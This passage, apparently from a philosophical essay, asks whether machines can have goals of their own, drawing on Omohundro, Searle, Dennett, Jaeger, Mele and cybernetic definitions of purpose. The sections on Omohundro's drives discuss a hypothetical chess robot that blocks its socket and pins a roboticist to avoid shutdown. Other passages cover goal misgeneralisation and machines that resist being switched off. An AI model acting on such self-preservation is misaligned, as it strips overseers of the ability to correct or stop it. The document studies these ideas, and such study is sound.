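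The objection succeeds for ordinary chess programs. A program that chooses among legal moves cannot choose to block a socket, because that isn't a legal move. With a thousand times the computing power, it would look further ahead in the game, but still nothing in its calculations would correspond to a plug. The author grants, however, that we could expect an algorithm with a wider search space to find the tactics Omohundro describes. A military drone that can identify and kill combatants might well kill its opponent if someone taught it chess. The author thinks that appealing to such a case begs the question. But Omohundro had this kind of case in mind. His robot predicts what the roboticist will do, so its search space must include roboticists and plugs.

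Whether the robot needs a command for what it does depends on what counts as a command. A chess program contains rules for generating moves and scoring positions, and applying them can lead it to sacrifice its queen in a position nobody has seen before, without any instruction for that particular sacrifice. Similarly, a robot that has instructions for moving and gripping, and can predict their effects, could work out how to hold a plug in its socket although nobody wrote an instruction to resist unplugging. With only 20 elementary actions, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible ten-step plans. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that each elementary action needs a command, but that doesn't mean anybody put in the plan.

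Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, responds to the charge that he attributes human instincts to machines. He argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess when you are off, then you should try to stay on. He says the same logic holds for anything that is trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria, apart from odd cases such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. This answers the charge because the argument doesn't assume fear or a love of life. But it shows only what would serve the goal. A system must also be able to work this out and act on it, which Omohundro assumes his ideally rational robot can do. In 2017 it was reasonable to doubt that such a system was coming, but today's AI agents work with files and websites, and their search spaces are much wider than that of chess.

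A defender of premise 2 can reply that the robot resists because of its chess goal, and that a person gave it that goal. Samuel would have called the resistance a subsidiary intention. This reply seems right, so the chess robot is not an example of a goal without a human source. It does show that a goal somebody chose can lead to another that nobody wanted. Johnson and Verdicchio would add that whoever built such a robot had behaved irresponsibly. Omohundro would presumably agree, since he was trying to persuade designers to be careful.

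### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Johnson and Verdicchio allow that an instruction may get into a robot's memory "indirectly by means of machine learning". They mention Google's experiments in training robot arms to open doors. The engineers supplied commands that roughly guided the arms. On each attempt, the software varied the movement slightly by adding small random numbers to the commands, and it kept the movements that worked best. The engineers chose the task, the starting commands and the method of variation, but none of them chose the movement that opened the door.

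They think such learning stays within limits that people have set. In their example, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter learned racial slurs from users and began repeating them. Microsoft had not expected this, but the bot could still only tweet, and it did not learn to use internet banking. This is true of that bot, but the limit came from what Microsoft had connected it to and had little to do with what it could learn. Developers now let many AI agents use a whole computer, which may well include internet banking, and so permit an enormous range of actions without choosing any particular one.

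Johnson and Verdicchio also discuss the philosopher Andreas Matthias's case of Sony's robot dog, AIBO. The dog discovers by experiment that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child while galloping around a flat. Matthias thinks nobody could have foreseen this and nobody is responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers who gave the dog a goal of saving power, and legs that can gallop, should also have given it a goal of avoiding obstacles. This is convincing about responsibility, but the designers' fault was leaving something out, and nobody had decided that the dog should gallop into children.

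In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever describe a case in which hardly any of the relevant facts are in the code. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. Its developers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With a different training set, the same underlying program could have learned to identify people's political affiliation or favourite films.

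The tracing argument links SmartCredit to the assessors and to the bank that chose the data. But the assessors' scores show only what the output should be in the old cases. Many different settings of the weights might fit those cases about equally well and still produce different outputs for Lucie. The bank cannot tell her whether her low income, her late card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter counted against her, so it can hardly have chosen which of them would. AI researchers worry about the same gap in systems that pursue goals, because it can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

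### Code as human writing

If premise 2 were logically necessary, none of these examples could count against it. *The Fallacy of Autonomous AI* (Schlienger, 2025) argues that it is "logically impossible" for a computer to be a separate thinking being, because computers run on code and code is human writing.

The argument relies on the philosopher Jacques Derrida's account of writing, in which a text remains after its author has gone and still works when people move it to a new context. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles had denied that code is writing in this sense, since a program may become unintelligible in a different programming language. Schlienger replies that most English speakers cannot read French, yet French is still a language. If code is a language like any other, then the meaning in a running program comes from people. In this view, a computer extends human thinking as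 a hammer extends the hand, and calling it autonomous hides the people acting through it. Schlienger accepts that AI has dangers but blames them on careless human thinking.

The warning about hidden people is sensible whether or not the rest is true. A bank that says "the computer refused you" is hiding behind its software. Schlienger also writes that humans have written every line of software code, but this argument doesn't fit SmartCredit well. SmartCredit's code would be the same if it had learned to guess favourite films. The difference lies in its weights, which a training procedure set, not a person. Nobody can read those weights either. When Lucie asks what the number 13,483 in the output of one unit means, the bank tells her that by itself it doesn't mean anything.

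Schlienger considers a similar objection, that the argument fits only simple if/then algorithms. Schlienger replies that linguistics would then fit only simple if/then meanings, because all computing depends on binary oppositions, just as all speech and text do. This reply proves too little, because recording a year's rainfall in ones and zeros does not make the rain a human composition. Schlienger also cites Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues, who argue that language models train only on the form of language and have no access to its meaning. If so, only the human in a conversation with a chatbot understands it. But a machine can steer toward a goal without understanding, as a homing torpedo does when it follows a ship.

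Derrida's account even works against the conclusion. If a text can operate without its author in contexts the author never imagined, it can also have effects the author never intended. A badly drafted will, for example, can distribute money in ways its author didn't intend.

### Aims that depend on an observer

The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion without relying on who wrote the code. He distinguished facts that hold whatever anyone thinks from facts that depend on observers. A mountain has its height whether or not anybody measures it, but a banknote is money only because people treat it as money. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises how he applied this distinction to computers. A computer can add 2 and 2 and output 4, but the output has no significance until somebody interprets it. The voltage changes in the circuits happen regardless,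 but they count as addition, or as an attack on the black king in chess, only because people interpret them that way, so the computer has only derived intentionality.

*Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle's conclusion that superintelligent computers have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so the prospect of their killing us "all by themselves" is "not a real danger".

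Searle would reject the incoherence argument as a whole, because on his view a machine with purposes of its own is conceivable. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) says that human beings are themselves machines, of a special biological kind, and that for all we know someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon chips. But in *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) holds that brains produce intentionality through their causal powers and that running a program is never enough by itself to produce it. In his illustration, a man in a room who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. His answers satisfy people outside the room, but he understands none of them. Searle therefore supports premise 2 for computers that merely run programs.

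Searle's reassurance about danger does not follow from his account of meaning. Suppose the chess robot has pinned the roboticist against a wall. Its arm is across the roboticist's chest regardless of what observers think, even if they determine whether it is playing chess. The torpedo also persists until it hits something, though it has no real motivation. This counts against a reply Searle might make, that we have no reason to expect a long campaign against us from a machine because, without real motivation, it has nothing to make it persist.

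### A vending machine in Panama

Searle's position depends on a contrast between people, who have purposes of their own, and machines, which have only the purposes we lend them. Daniel Dennett attacks this contrast with two thought experiments in his essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*.

Dennett's first example is a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, which we can say means "this is a quarter". Some worthless metal discs also put the machine into state Q, which we call a mistake. Nothing in the mechanism distinguishes these mistakes from successes. They count as mistakes only because the machine's designers and owners wanted it to detect quarters.

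Now somebody ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panamanian quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and vending machines cannot tell the two apart. The machine goes into the same state as before, but the state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", and a US quarter counts as a fake. Dennett thinks that when the meaning changed depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, it gets the first one right. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and the state acquires its new meaning only when somebody notices that the machine is useful and starts using it.

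Searle and his allies can accept all of this, because it is a standard example of derived intentionality. They would insist that people are different. If a man looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse, there is a fact about what he is thinking that does not depend on how anyone else interprets or uses him. Dennett denies that there is any such fact, and his other thought experiment is meant to weaken our intuition that there is one.

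### The robot that guards a sleeper

You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule must be kept cold and safe for over four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to do it. A fixed installation couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through it, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and move away from danger. Other people may have had the same idea, so your robot may have to compete or form alliances with theirs. Because you will be asleep, it must make its own plans.

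A robot you designed to keep you alive would set itself subsidiary goals, some of which might take a century to achieve. Dennett points out that some of these goals might be bad for you, despite your best efforts. Another robot might even persuade yours to give up its mission for another. Searle's side holds that the robot still has no purposes of its own, however well it plans and talks, because everything it "wants" derives from your wish to survive.

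Dennett then applies the same reasoning to us. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes, shaped by natural selection to pass those genes on. If the robot's purposes are merely derived because it exists to preserve a sleeper, then so are ours, because we exist to preserve our genes. Yet we can act against the spread of our genes, as when we use contraception, and we still regard our purposes as real. Dennett concludes that human purposes are both real and derived, and that a robot's could be too.

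Dennett admits that the robot had a designer with a plan, whereas natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He thinks this is an advantage. If every purpose derived from an earlier one held by a mind, the explanation would never end, so it is better for the chain to end in a process that has no mind. In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, Dennett traces this idea to one of Darwin's critics, who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory, to make a perfect machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett accepts this as a correct description of evolution and credits Turing with a parallel discovery, that a machine can compute perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

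Searle thought the same difference refuted the argument. In his view, Darwin's great achievement was to remove purpose from evolution, and talk of what genes want is only a metaphor. The sleeper can give the robot a purpose because the sleeper has one, whereas natural selection has none to pass on. Evolution explains how we came to have brains, and our brains produce purposes that are ours from the start. Dennett says that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. A defender of Searle can reply that the paper list needs a reader, while a woman who remembers that she needs milk doesn't have to interpret her own thought.

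Searle seems to have the better of the argument about borrowing. If natural selection has no purposes, then human purposes are not derived in the way a vending machine's are. But this makes premise 2 harder to defend, because Searle must then accept that a process without purposes produced beings with purposes of their own. He does accept this, and attributes it to the causal powers of brains. So a thing's origin cannot settle whether it has purposes of its own. If computers lack them, the reason must be something about how computers work now, as Searle always maintained, and we cannot learn that from knowing who designed them.

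Dennett's position is also hard to accept. If only function and use settle what a state means, then sometimes there is no fact about what a person is thinking, and many people find that impossible to believe of themselves. Premise 2 does not depend on resolving this, because Dennett and his opponents can agree about how the robot might behave. If it leaves to serve another robot's project, the sleeper loses a guardian whether the robot has a new purpose, as Dennett will say, or only behaves as if it had one, as Searle will say.

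### Where a goal came from and what it steers toward

Suppose a woman sets her thermostat to 20 °C, but its sensor reads five degrees too low, so the heating stays on until the room reaches 25 °C. If she opens a window and the room cools, the heating returns it to 25 °C. In the minimal sense of "goal" that applies to simple machines, the system's goal is a room at 25 °C. Nobody chose that temperature, although everything about the system traces back to people, since the woman chose the setting and an engineer chose the sensor.

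Tracing where a system's goal came from means asking who designed the system, who trained it and on what, whereas identifying what it steers toward means asking what it would do if circumstances changed. The same history can lead to different goals, as when two copies of a program learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Different histories can also lead to the same goal. For example, an engineer might write a rule that makes one robot avoid stairs, while another robot learns to avoid them after falling down them.

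"Every goal in a machine comes from a person" can therefore mean two things. If it means that people's choices are somewhere in the history of every machine, it is true, and Johnson and Verdicchio are right to insist on it when someone has to answer for the damage. But a machine can still steer toward something nobody wanted. If it means that some person chose each outcome a machine steers toward, it is false, because the thermostat steers toward 25 when the woman chose 20. She needs another thermometer to discover this, since the dial shows only the temperature she set.

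## What it would take for a machine to govern itself

The thermostat with the faulty sensor steers toward a temperature nobody chose, but no one would say that it governs itself. Premise 3 of the incoherence argument is that a machine that broke free of human purposes would act on purposes of its own. If 25 °C counts as the thermostat's own purpose, then machines with their own purposes are already common. Defenders of the argument usually mean something stronger, that the machine would govern itself by setting or endorsing its own ends. Philosophers and biologists disagree about what self-government requires, and it is doubtful that a machine would need it to break free.

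### Losing a ruler

To be autonomous is to rule oneself and not be subject to an outside law. In Kant's ethics, a will is autonomous when it follows moral laws that it gives itself, and heteronomous when something outside it, such as the laws of nature, determines what it does. An autonomous technology would therefore be free of outside law. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner observed that the outside law proper to technology would seem to be human will, so calling technology autonomous reverses the expected order, in which people control their instruments. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose work Winner drew on, concluded that people could have no autonomy if technology had it.

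Winner was writing about technology as a whole rather than any particular machine, and admitted that the idea was on the surface "patently bizarre". It interested Winner because so many level-headed people reported it, and because Western thinkers had long assumed that people control what they make. Aristotle classed slaves as living instruments and said that masters would not need them if a shuttle could weave by itself, like the tripods in Homer that walked into the assembly of the gods of their own accord. Such tools would replace the worker but still have a master, since Aristotle imagined them working on command or by anticipating what was wanted.

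A tool that stopped obeying would not necessarily govern itself. A kite whose string snaps is free of the child's control, but the wind then determines where it goes, which in Kant's terms is heteronomy. Winner's reversal describes only instruments that have escaped control, so it does not establish Premise 3, which requires that they also govern themselves.

### Working alone and acting on principle

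Machines with operational autonomy, which work without anyone stepping in, are common. Besides their share-trading program, Johnson and Verdicchio give the example of a device that waters a garden. If it runs on a timer, its owners must switch it off after heavy rain and run it for longer in a heatwave. A device with a humidity sensor makes both adjustments itself. A robot with wheels and arms would have even more operational autonomy, because it could go round all the gardens in the area, test the soil and fetch water where the plants need it.

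Johnson and Verdicchio contrast this with Kant's idea of human autonomy. A leaf turns toward the sun in accordance with a law of nature, but a person who keeps a promise acts on an idea of what the moral law requires. A neighbour who waters your tomatoes because she promised to could have decided not to, whereas the robot waters them because its sensor reads dry. Johnson and Verdicchio worry that people who confuse the two kinds of autonomy will conclude that programming cannot keep a machine within bounds. They are right that the robot has no free will, but programming can still fail to keep it within bounds for more ordinary reasons, such as the programmer forgetting to account for rain.

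### Degrees of self-government

Kant's account offers little help in examining a machine to see how close it comes to governing itself. In 1996 the philosopher Margaret Boden proposed treating autonomy as a matter of degree and suggested three things to look for. Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, explains her proposal and argues that it leaves something out.

Boden asks how far a thing's own past has shaped its behaviour. Two spaniels from the same litter will behave differently at the kerb if a car has hit one of them. She also asks how far the mechanisms that direct its behaviour arose within it rather than being designed from outside. Wheeler's illustration is a computer simulation by Craig Reynolds, in which each virtual bird follows three rules: don't get too close to the birds nearby, don't get too far from them, and fly at about their speed. The birds form a flock that holds together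 as it passes obstacles, although Reynolds wrote no instruction for the flock as a whole. Slime moulds organise themselves too, so self-organisation cannot be enough for self-government. Her last question is how far the thing can examine and change its own mechanisms, as a man might notice that he interrupts people and train himself to stop.

Wheeler thinks a machine could do well on all of these and still not be the kind people fear, whose goals diverge radically from ours. A fully autonomous agent would also have to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. Wheeler admits that this raises hard questions, such as what makes a plan one's own and whether making one requires consciousness.

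Suppose a small publisher uses an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices. Training has shaped nearly everything the agent does, so it seems to do well on learning from experience. But Boden wanted learning to produce individuals, and thousands of other firms may be running copies with the same weights, which usually stay fixed once the developer releases the model. If the agent learns on Monday that a bookshop in Leeds pays only after a phone call, it can use this on Tuesday only if its software saved a note and gives it back to the model.

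The agent's mechanisms are partly self-generated. Nobody wrote a rule for how stern its reminders should be, but a score that developers chose directs every adjustment to its weights in training. Reynolds's simulated birds, by contrast, form a flock without anything scoring the result.

The agent's capacity for reflection is more impressive. Wheeler wrote in about 2019 that the best models of reflection were arguably still the older AI programs that manipulated explicit rules. Today a language model can write a plan, criticise it and draft a better one, and some agents can edit the notes and instructions they will run on next time. But agents usually cannot change their own weights, and their written criticisms do not always affect what they do next.

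The agent has nothing like a life-plan. It chases invoices because the publisher set it to, and it stops when the last bookshop has paid. Wheeler suggests that a machine might get closer to planning a life by taking on new "pro-attitudes", the beliefs, desires and values that govern how an agent approaches the world. Wheeler cites Fay Niker and colleagues, who think the brain may do this by Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities in light of evidence. AI researchers already use this method.

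It is easy to see how this works for beliefs. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that phone calls work on the Leeds bookshop. If they work, the chance of payment the next day is 0.8, and if they don't, it is 0.2. The agent calls and the shop pays the next day. The probability that calls work is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The agent has found a better way to collect money, but the calculation has no bearing on whether collecting money is worth doing. It is hard to say what would count as evidence for a desire. Bayesian inference is therefore much better at explaining how a machine could improve its methods than how it could acquire goals of its own.

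In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson also regards autonomy as a continuum, and compares machines with nations. No nation fully controls what happens within its borders, because its neighbours affect its costs, its resources and its people. Yet Bryson calls the language models behind chatbots "by no means autonomous", since they consist of a model derived from human culture, restraints that developers trained into it, and a memory of each user. If autonomy comes in degrees, this must mean that they have very little autonomy rather than none. The invoice agent has more operational autonomy than a chatbot that only talks, but hardly more of a life-plan.

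Bryson also mentions a study in which people who could see more of how a humanoid robot worked understood it better and perceived it as less autonomous. The study was only a pilot, but it suggests that people may think a machine governs itself partly because they can't see what it is doing.

### What a bacterium has to lose

Boden and Wheeler assume that the right mechanism could govern itself whatever it was made of. Some biologists think this overlooks where purposes come from. In the 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, for what living cells do. Varela considered a system autonomous if its processes depend on one another and together produce and maintain the boundary between it and its surroundings.

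The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how a cell governs itself. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the chemistry inside the cell is right. The chemistry stays right because the cell's membrane, which consists of those proteins and fats, controls what goes in and out. Each process depends on the others. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while by melting the wax it burns, but it does not make new wax or wick.

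Like Nicholson, Jaeger thinks that organisms act on their own behalf because they must keep working to stay alive, so some things are good for them and others are bad. This is true even of a bacterium swimming toward food, though it has no thoughts or intentions. An algorithm has no such need, since someone can store it, erase it and load it again, and it will run as well as before. Jaeger had argued in 2022, with Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman, that things begin to matter only where there is life. He grants that software can have "a certain degree of autonomy", because it can choose among tasks without human intervention. But he holds that if it acts at all, it acts on behalf of some person or organisation.

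Jaeger also argues that organisms can work out what is relevant, while algorithms can't. An algorithm needs a search space, which somebody can define only if they already know which features of the situation matter. If finding those features is itself a search, it needs its own search space, and so on without end. Even a bacterium escapes this regress, because evolution has equipped it to tell food from poison, and the difference matters to its survival. In Jaeger's view, software never faces the regress, because people have defined its variables and objectives in advance.

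In *Rage against the machine*, Alva Noë similarly argues that human thinking is a kind of resistance, and that no machine resists in this way. A pianist struggles with the demands of the keyboard, and that struggle is part of what makes the music. People quarrel over words as they talk, which changes the language. A computer, Noë argues, can make moves in our games, but it has no concerns of its own and invents no new games.

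This is resistance to the rules and values of an activity, which is different from resistance to being switched off. Omohundro's chess robot blocks its socket to avoid being unplugged, so that it can win more games, but it does not evaluate whether chess is worth playing. Even if Noë is entirely right about thinking, a machine could still make it hard for people to switch it off.

### Whether stakes require a living body

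The biological objection is a good reason to doubt that the invoice agent has ends of its own. It is less useful for judging self-government, because a bacterium passes its test but doesn't govern itself as a person does. A bacterium has something to lose, but it can't consider its ends, endorse them or keep a promise. Wheeler notes that someone would still have to work out how Varela's technical idea of autonomy relates to the ordinary one in ethics. The agent can at least produce criticism of its own plans, but it has nothing at stake, so it doesn't govern itself as a person does either.

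People also have ends that go against their survival. A prisoner on hunger strike may starve to death for a cause. Jaeger explains that most self-sacrifice among organisms benefits their offspring, their relatives or others of their kind, and he treats human suicide as a rare exception that takes considerable effort. He could add that refusing food is a protest only for a creature that needs food. That is a fair reply, but it allows that a living thing can come to have ends that no longer serve its life. The need to stay alive may explain how ends first arose, even if some ends now have nothing to do with survival. This leaves open whether ends could arise in some other way.

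In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) accept much of the biological view, but they worry that researchers who attribute agency to life without explaining how it could emerge gradually from simpler matter come close to vitalism, the old idea that living things have something special that science cannot explain. They separate four conditions that other writers often treat as one. Autonomy is a system's ability to renew the constraints that hold it together. Goal-directedness is maintaining whatever keeps the system viable. Agency begins when the system adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures, and open-endedness is the ability to change the range of futures open to it. They do not think that having purposes from within is enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

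Others dispute what Jaeger says about computation. In 2024 Jaeger and several colleagues argued that no algorithm could fully capture how organisms pick out what is relevant. *Closing the Loop* (2024) replies that they considered only conventional computers and ignored other kinds of computation. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) offers a mathematical model meant to formalise the ability to pick out what is relevant. The debate about consciousness involves the same disagreement. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks consciousness is inseparable from biological life, with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who hold that "life is inherently computational". If Agüera y Arcas and Manyika are right, a computer might one day have something to lose. But these arguments concern machines that someone might build,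 and they give no reason to think that the invoice agent cares whether invoices are paid.

Jaeger infers from the biology that a general AI running free outside its computational environment is extremely unlikely. He reasons in part that software affects the world only by influencing its users or through equipment that people have connected to it. Since 2023 people have connected a lot of equipment to it, and the invoice agent can send real letters to bookshops. Something can also do a lot of harm without having stakes in Jaeger's sense. A virus is not autopoietic, because it has no metabolism and cannot make anything without a cell's machinery, but it still spreads.

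### Ernie's library

A defender of premise 3 could appeal to design instead of biology, and argue that a machine's ends can never be its own because its makers gave them to it. The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case that tests this idea on a human being, and Gudmunsen (2023) applies it to machines in *Artificial Moral Agency*.

In a thought experiment, a goddess called Diana wants a village library to open in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, so its present state and its laws allow only one future, and she knows enough about both to work out what any zygote will grow up to do. She assembles a zygote atom by atom inside a woman named Mary. It grows into Ernie, a thoughtful and self-controlled man. Thirty years later he weighs the reasons, decides that the village ought to have a library, and opens one. In an extended version of the case, Diana has planned everything that Ernie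 will ever do.

Mele's argument from this case has two premises. The first is that Ernie is not free or responsible for what he does, because of how Diana made him. The second is that Ernie does not differ in any relevant way from anyone else in a deterministic universe, since earlier events settle what everyone there does. It follows that nobody in such a universe is free.

Some philosophers answer that Ernie *is* free. Harry Frankfurt held that responsibility depends on what we are, not how we came to be that way, so Ernie is responsible if he identifies with what moves him to act. John Martin Fischer agrees about Ernie but not about Beth, another of Mele's characters. Beth is an easy-going philosopher whose dean hires scientists to override her values with those of a hard-working colleague, whereas Ernie never had any other values. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer imagines an ordinary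 couple who conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do, and argues that those intentions make no difference to his responsibility thirty years later.

Mickelson thinks that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself, not because his universe is deterministic. Nobody creates himself, so if self-government required self-creation, neither people nor machines would have it. Ordinary people may not share the intuition behind the argument. Cova reports in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that their judgements about zygote cases do not support it.

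Gudmunsen argues that Ernie is not autonomous, because you are not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the "causal source" of your doing it. The causal source is the cause on which the result depends most reliably across a range of circumstances. Whether you go home this evening normally depends most reliably on your own decision, so you are the source. Whether Ernie opens the library depends most reliably on Diana. Evolution and chance also shape people, but they are not agents, so Gudmunsen does not think they take away anyone's autonomy. The actions of present-day AI systems depend most reliably on their designers, which would mean that none of them is autonomous. Gudmunsen thinks the best hope of making an autonomous one is to let it evolve.

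Suppose that lightning, not Diana, had put the same atoms together by chance. Ernie would be the same man and would open the same library for the same reasons, but by Gudmunsen's condition he would now be autonomous. Gudmunsen accepts a similar result for Beth if her new values come from passing through an electrical field and not from the dean's scientists. That may be right about blame, where it matters whether somebody else arranged things. It is less convincing about whether Ernie's ends are his own, because he wants the library either way and would be just as upset if it burned down.

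So being designed does not seem to prevent someone from having ends of his own. Jaeger could say that Ernie has them because he is alive. If so, the invoice agent lacks ends because nothing is at stake for it, and it would still lack them if nobody had designed it.

Diana is also a poor model for people who train AI systems. Her calculations are perfect, so Ernie never does anything she did not choose. The developers of a large network cannot calculate what it will do in every situation, so it may do things they did not choose.

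### A watering robot in a wet summer

Wheeler starts from the intuition that only a fully autonomous machine would pose the threat people fear from a superintelligence, but regards a milder kind of autonomy as arguably more pressing. A machine has this kind when people hand it control, as they do with self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her about six seconds before the impact and classed her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, and then as a bicycle. With about a second left, it determined that the car needed to brake hard. But engineers had left the car without automatic emergency braking because they feared that false alarms would make it behave erratically. The car had no life-plan, had nothing at stake, and wasn't steering toward her, so the case shows only that a machine can kill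 someone without governing itself.

The robot that waters the neighbourhood's gardens could not only fail to stop but also pursue a result nobody wanted. Suppose its engineers trained it during a drought, when wetter soil always meant healthier plants, and it learned to make the soil as wet as possible. The following summer is rainy, but the robot keeps watering flower beds that are already sodden. When the sun dries one out a little, the robot adds more water, and when a neighbour shuts off a tap, it rolls to the next one. It needs only operational autonomy to do this. It has not reflected on gardening or endorsed a goal, and it has nothing to lose.

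Self-government would probably make this robot safer. Autonomy in Kant's sense means following a moral law, not doing as one likes. An autonomous robot could recognise that it should not be drowning other people's roses, and stop.

Defenders of premise 3 can call this robot broken rather than free, and reserve the word "free" for machines that set their own ends. Premise 3 is then true by definition, and the incoherence argument applies only to such machines. Someone who accepted that argument, and felt certain that no machine will ever plan its own life, would still be unwise to leave the robot running unattended.

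## How to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal

The watering robot seemed to have a goal because, when a neighbour shut off one tap, it rolled to the next. The unintended-goals view depends on judgements like this. If a machine's goal were whatever people made it for, no machine could have an unintended one, so the view needs a definition of "goal" that doesn't refer to the maker. Researchers have proposed several since 1943, and have recently begun to measure how strongly language models pursue goals.

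### Torpedoes, clocks and stones

The oldest of these definitions comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay proposes studying an object only through its inputs and outputs. It calls an object's behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation in time or space to something else. The behaviour must also be active, meaning the object itself supplies the energy.

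Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that not all machines are purposeful. A clock has a function, but it has no goal because its hands do not move toward any particular final condition. A gun is useful for hitting things, but its owner can also fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target has both a function and a goal, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call it "intrinsically purposeful".

The torpedo works by negative feedback, in which the gap between where a thing is and where it should be controls what it does next. Suppose a homing missile is pointing 10 degrees away from an aeroplane. Every second it measures its error e and turns back by k times that amount, which leaves an error of

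e − k × e = (1 − k) × e

If k is 0.5, the error shrinks from 10 degrees to 5 and then to 2.5. If the aeroplane swerves, the missile starts correcting the new error. If k is 2.5, the missile overshoots by more each time, so an error of 10 degrees on one side becomes 15 on the other and then 22.5 on the first side. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

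A falling stone also ends up in a definite place, but it has no goal under this definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues class the flight of a thrown object as passive because all its energy comes from the throw, and a falling stone is passive in the same way. Nothing corrects the stone's course either, so if it lands on a ledge halfway down a cliff, it stays there.

### The debate of 1950

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly every term in the essay. The essay defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. It never defines the "correlation" between an object and its goal, and in ordinary usage any two things related in some way are correlated. Taylor's most serious objection was that nobody can pick out the goal of an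 inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A missile that hits an aeroplane also reaches a certain height, makes a loud noise and destroys itself, and we may call the hit its goal only because we know what missiles are for.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complaining that there was little in their paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". They also changed their classification. According to Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, they now allowed that passive objects such as a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel could behave purposefully. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes another of their examples, in which a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sense organs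 and controls guided the car instead of a human driver.

The car example is a good answer to Taylor's most serious objection. The man can cross the road and see whether the car follows him, without knowing who built it or why. Likewise, a pilot can dive to find out whether the missile is tracking the aeroplane or merely climbing to a certain height. The compass needle is a weaker example. If a needle that swings back to north is behaving purposefully, it is hard to see why a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl is not, and even the falling stone starts to look like a borderline case.

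Taylor thought that purposeful behaviour involves desires and beliefs, in a broad sense. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. A missile has neither beliefs nor desires as most people understand those words, so on Taylor's view it has no purpose.

### Treating a thing as if it had reasons

Dennett also connects goals with beliefs and desires, but his conditions for having them are much easier to meet. He thinks we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. We can predict what a system will do by applying the laws of physics to what it is made of, which he calls the physical stance. We can also treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly, which he calls the intentional stance.

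*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three examples. Supposing that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". A mechanical description of a program that plays the board game Go would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

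One objection is that this makes a system's goals depend on what the observer finds convenient. Suppose the engineer who wrote a robot vacuum cleaner's software predicts its movements from the code, while its owner predicts them by supposing that it wants to clean under the sofa. Whether the robot has a goal can hardly depend on which of them is watching. Searle would add that a goal that depends on someone's interpretation is just another case of derived intentionality.

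The objection is right that observers choose which description to use, and that their choice depends on what they know and how fast they can calculate. But the system's behavior determines whether their predictions come true. Someone who thinks that the stone wants to reach the ground should expect it to roll off the ledge, and it stays where it is.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if the best description of it is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if the best description is a goal that it pursues. If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then

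P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

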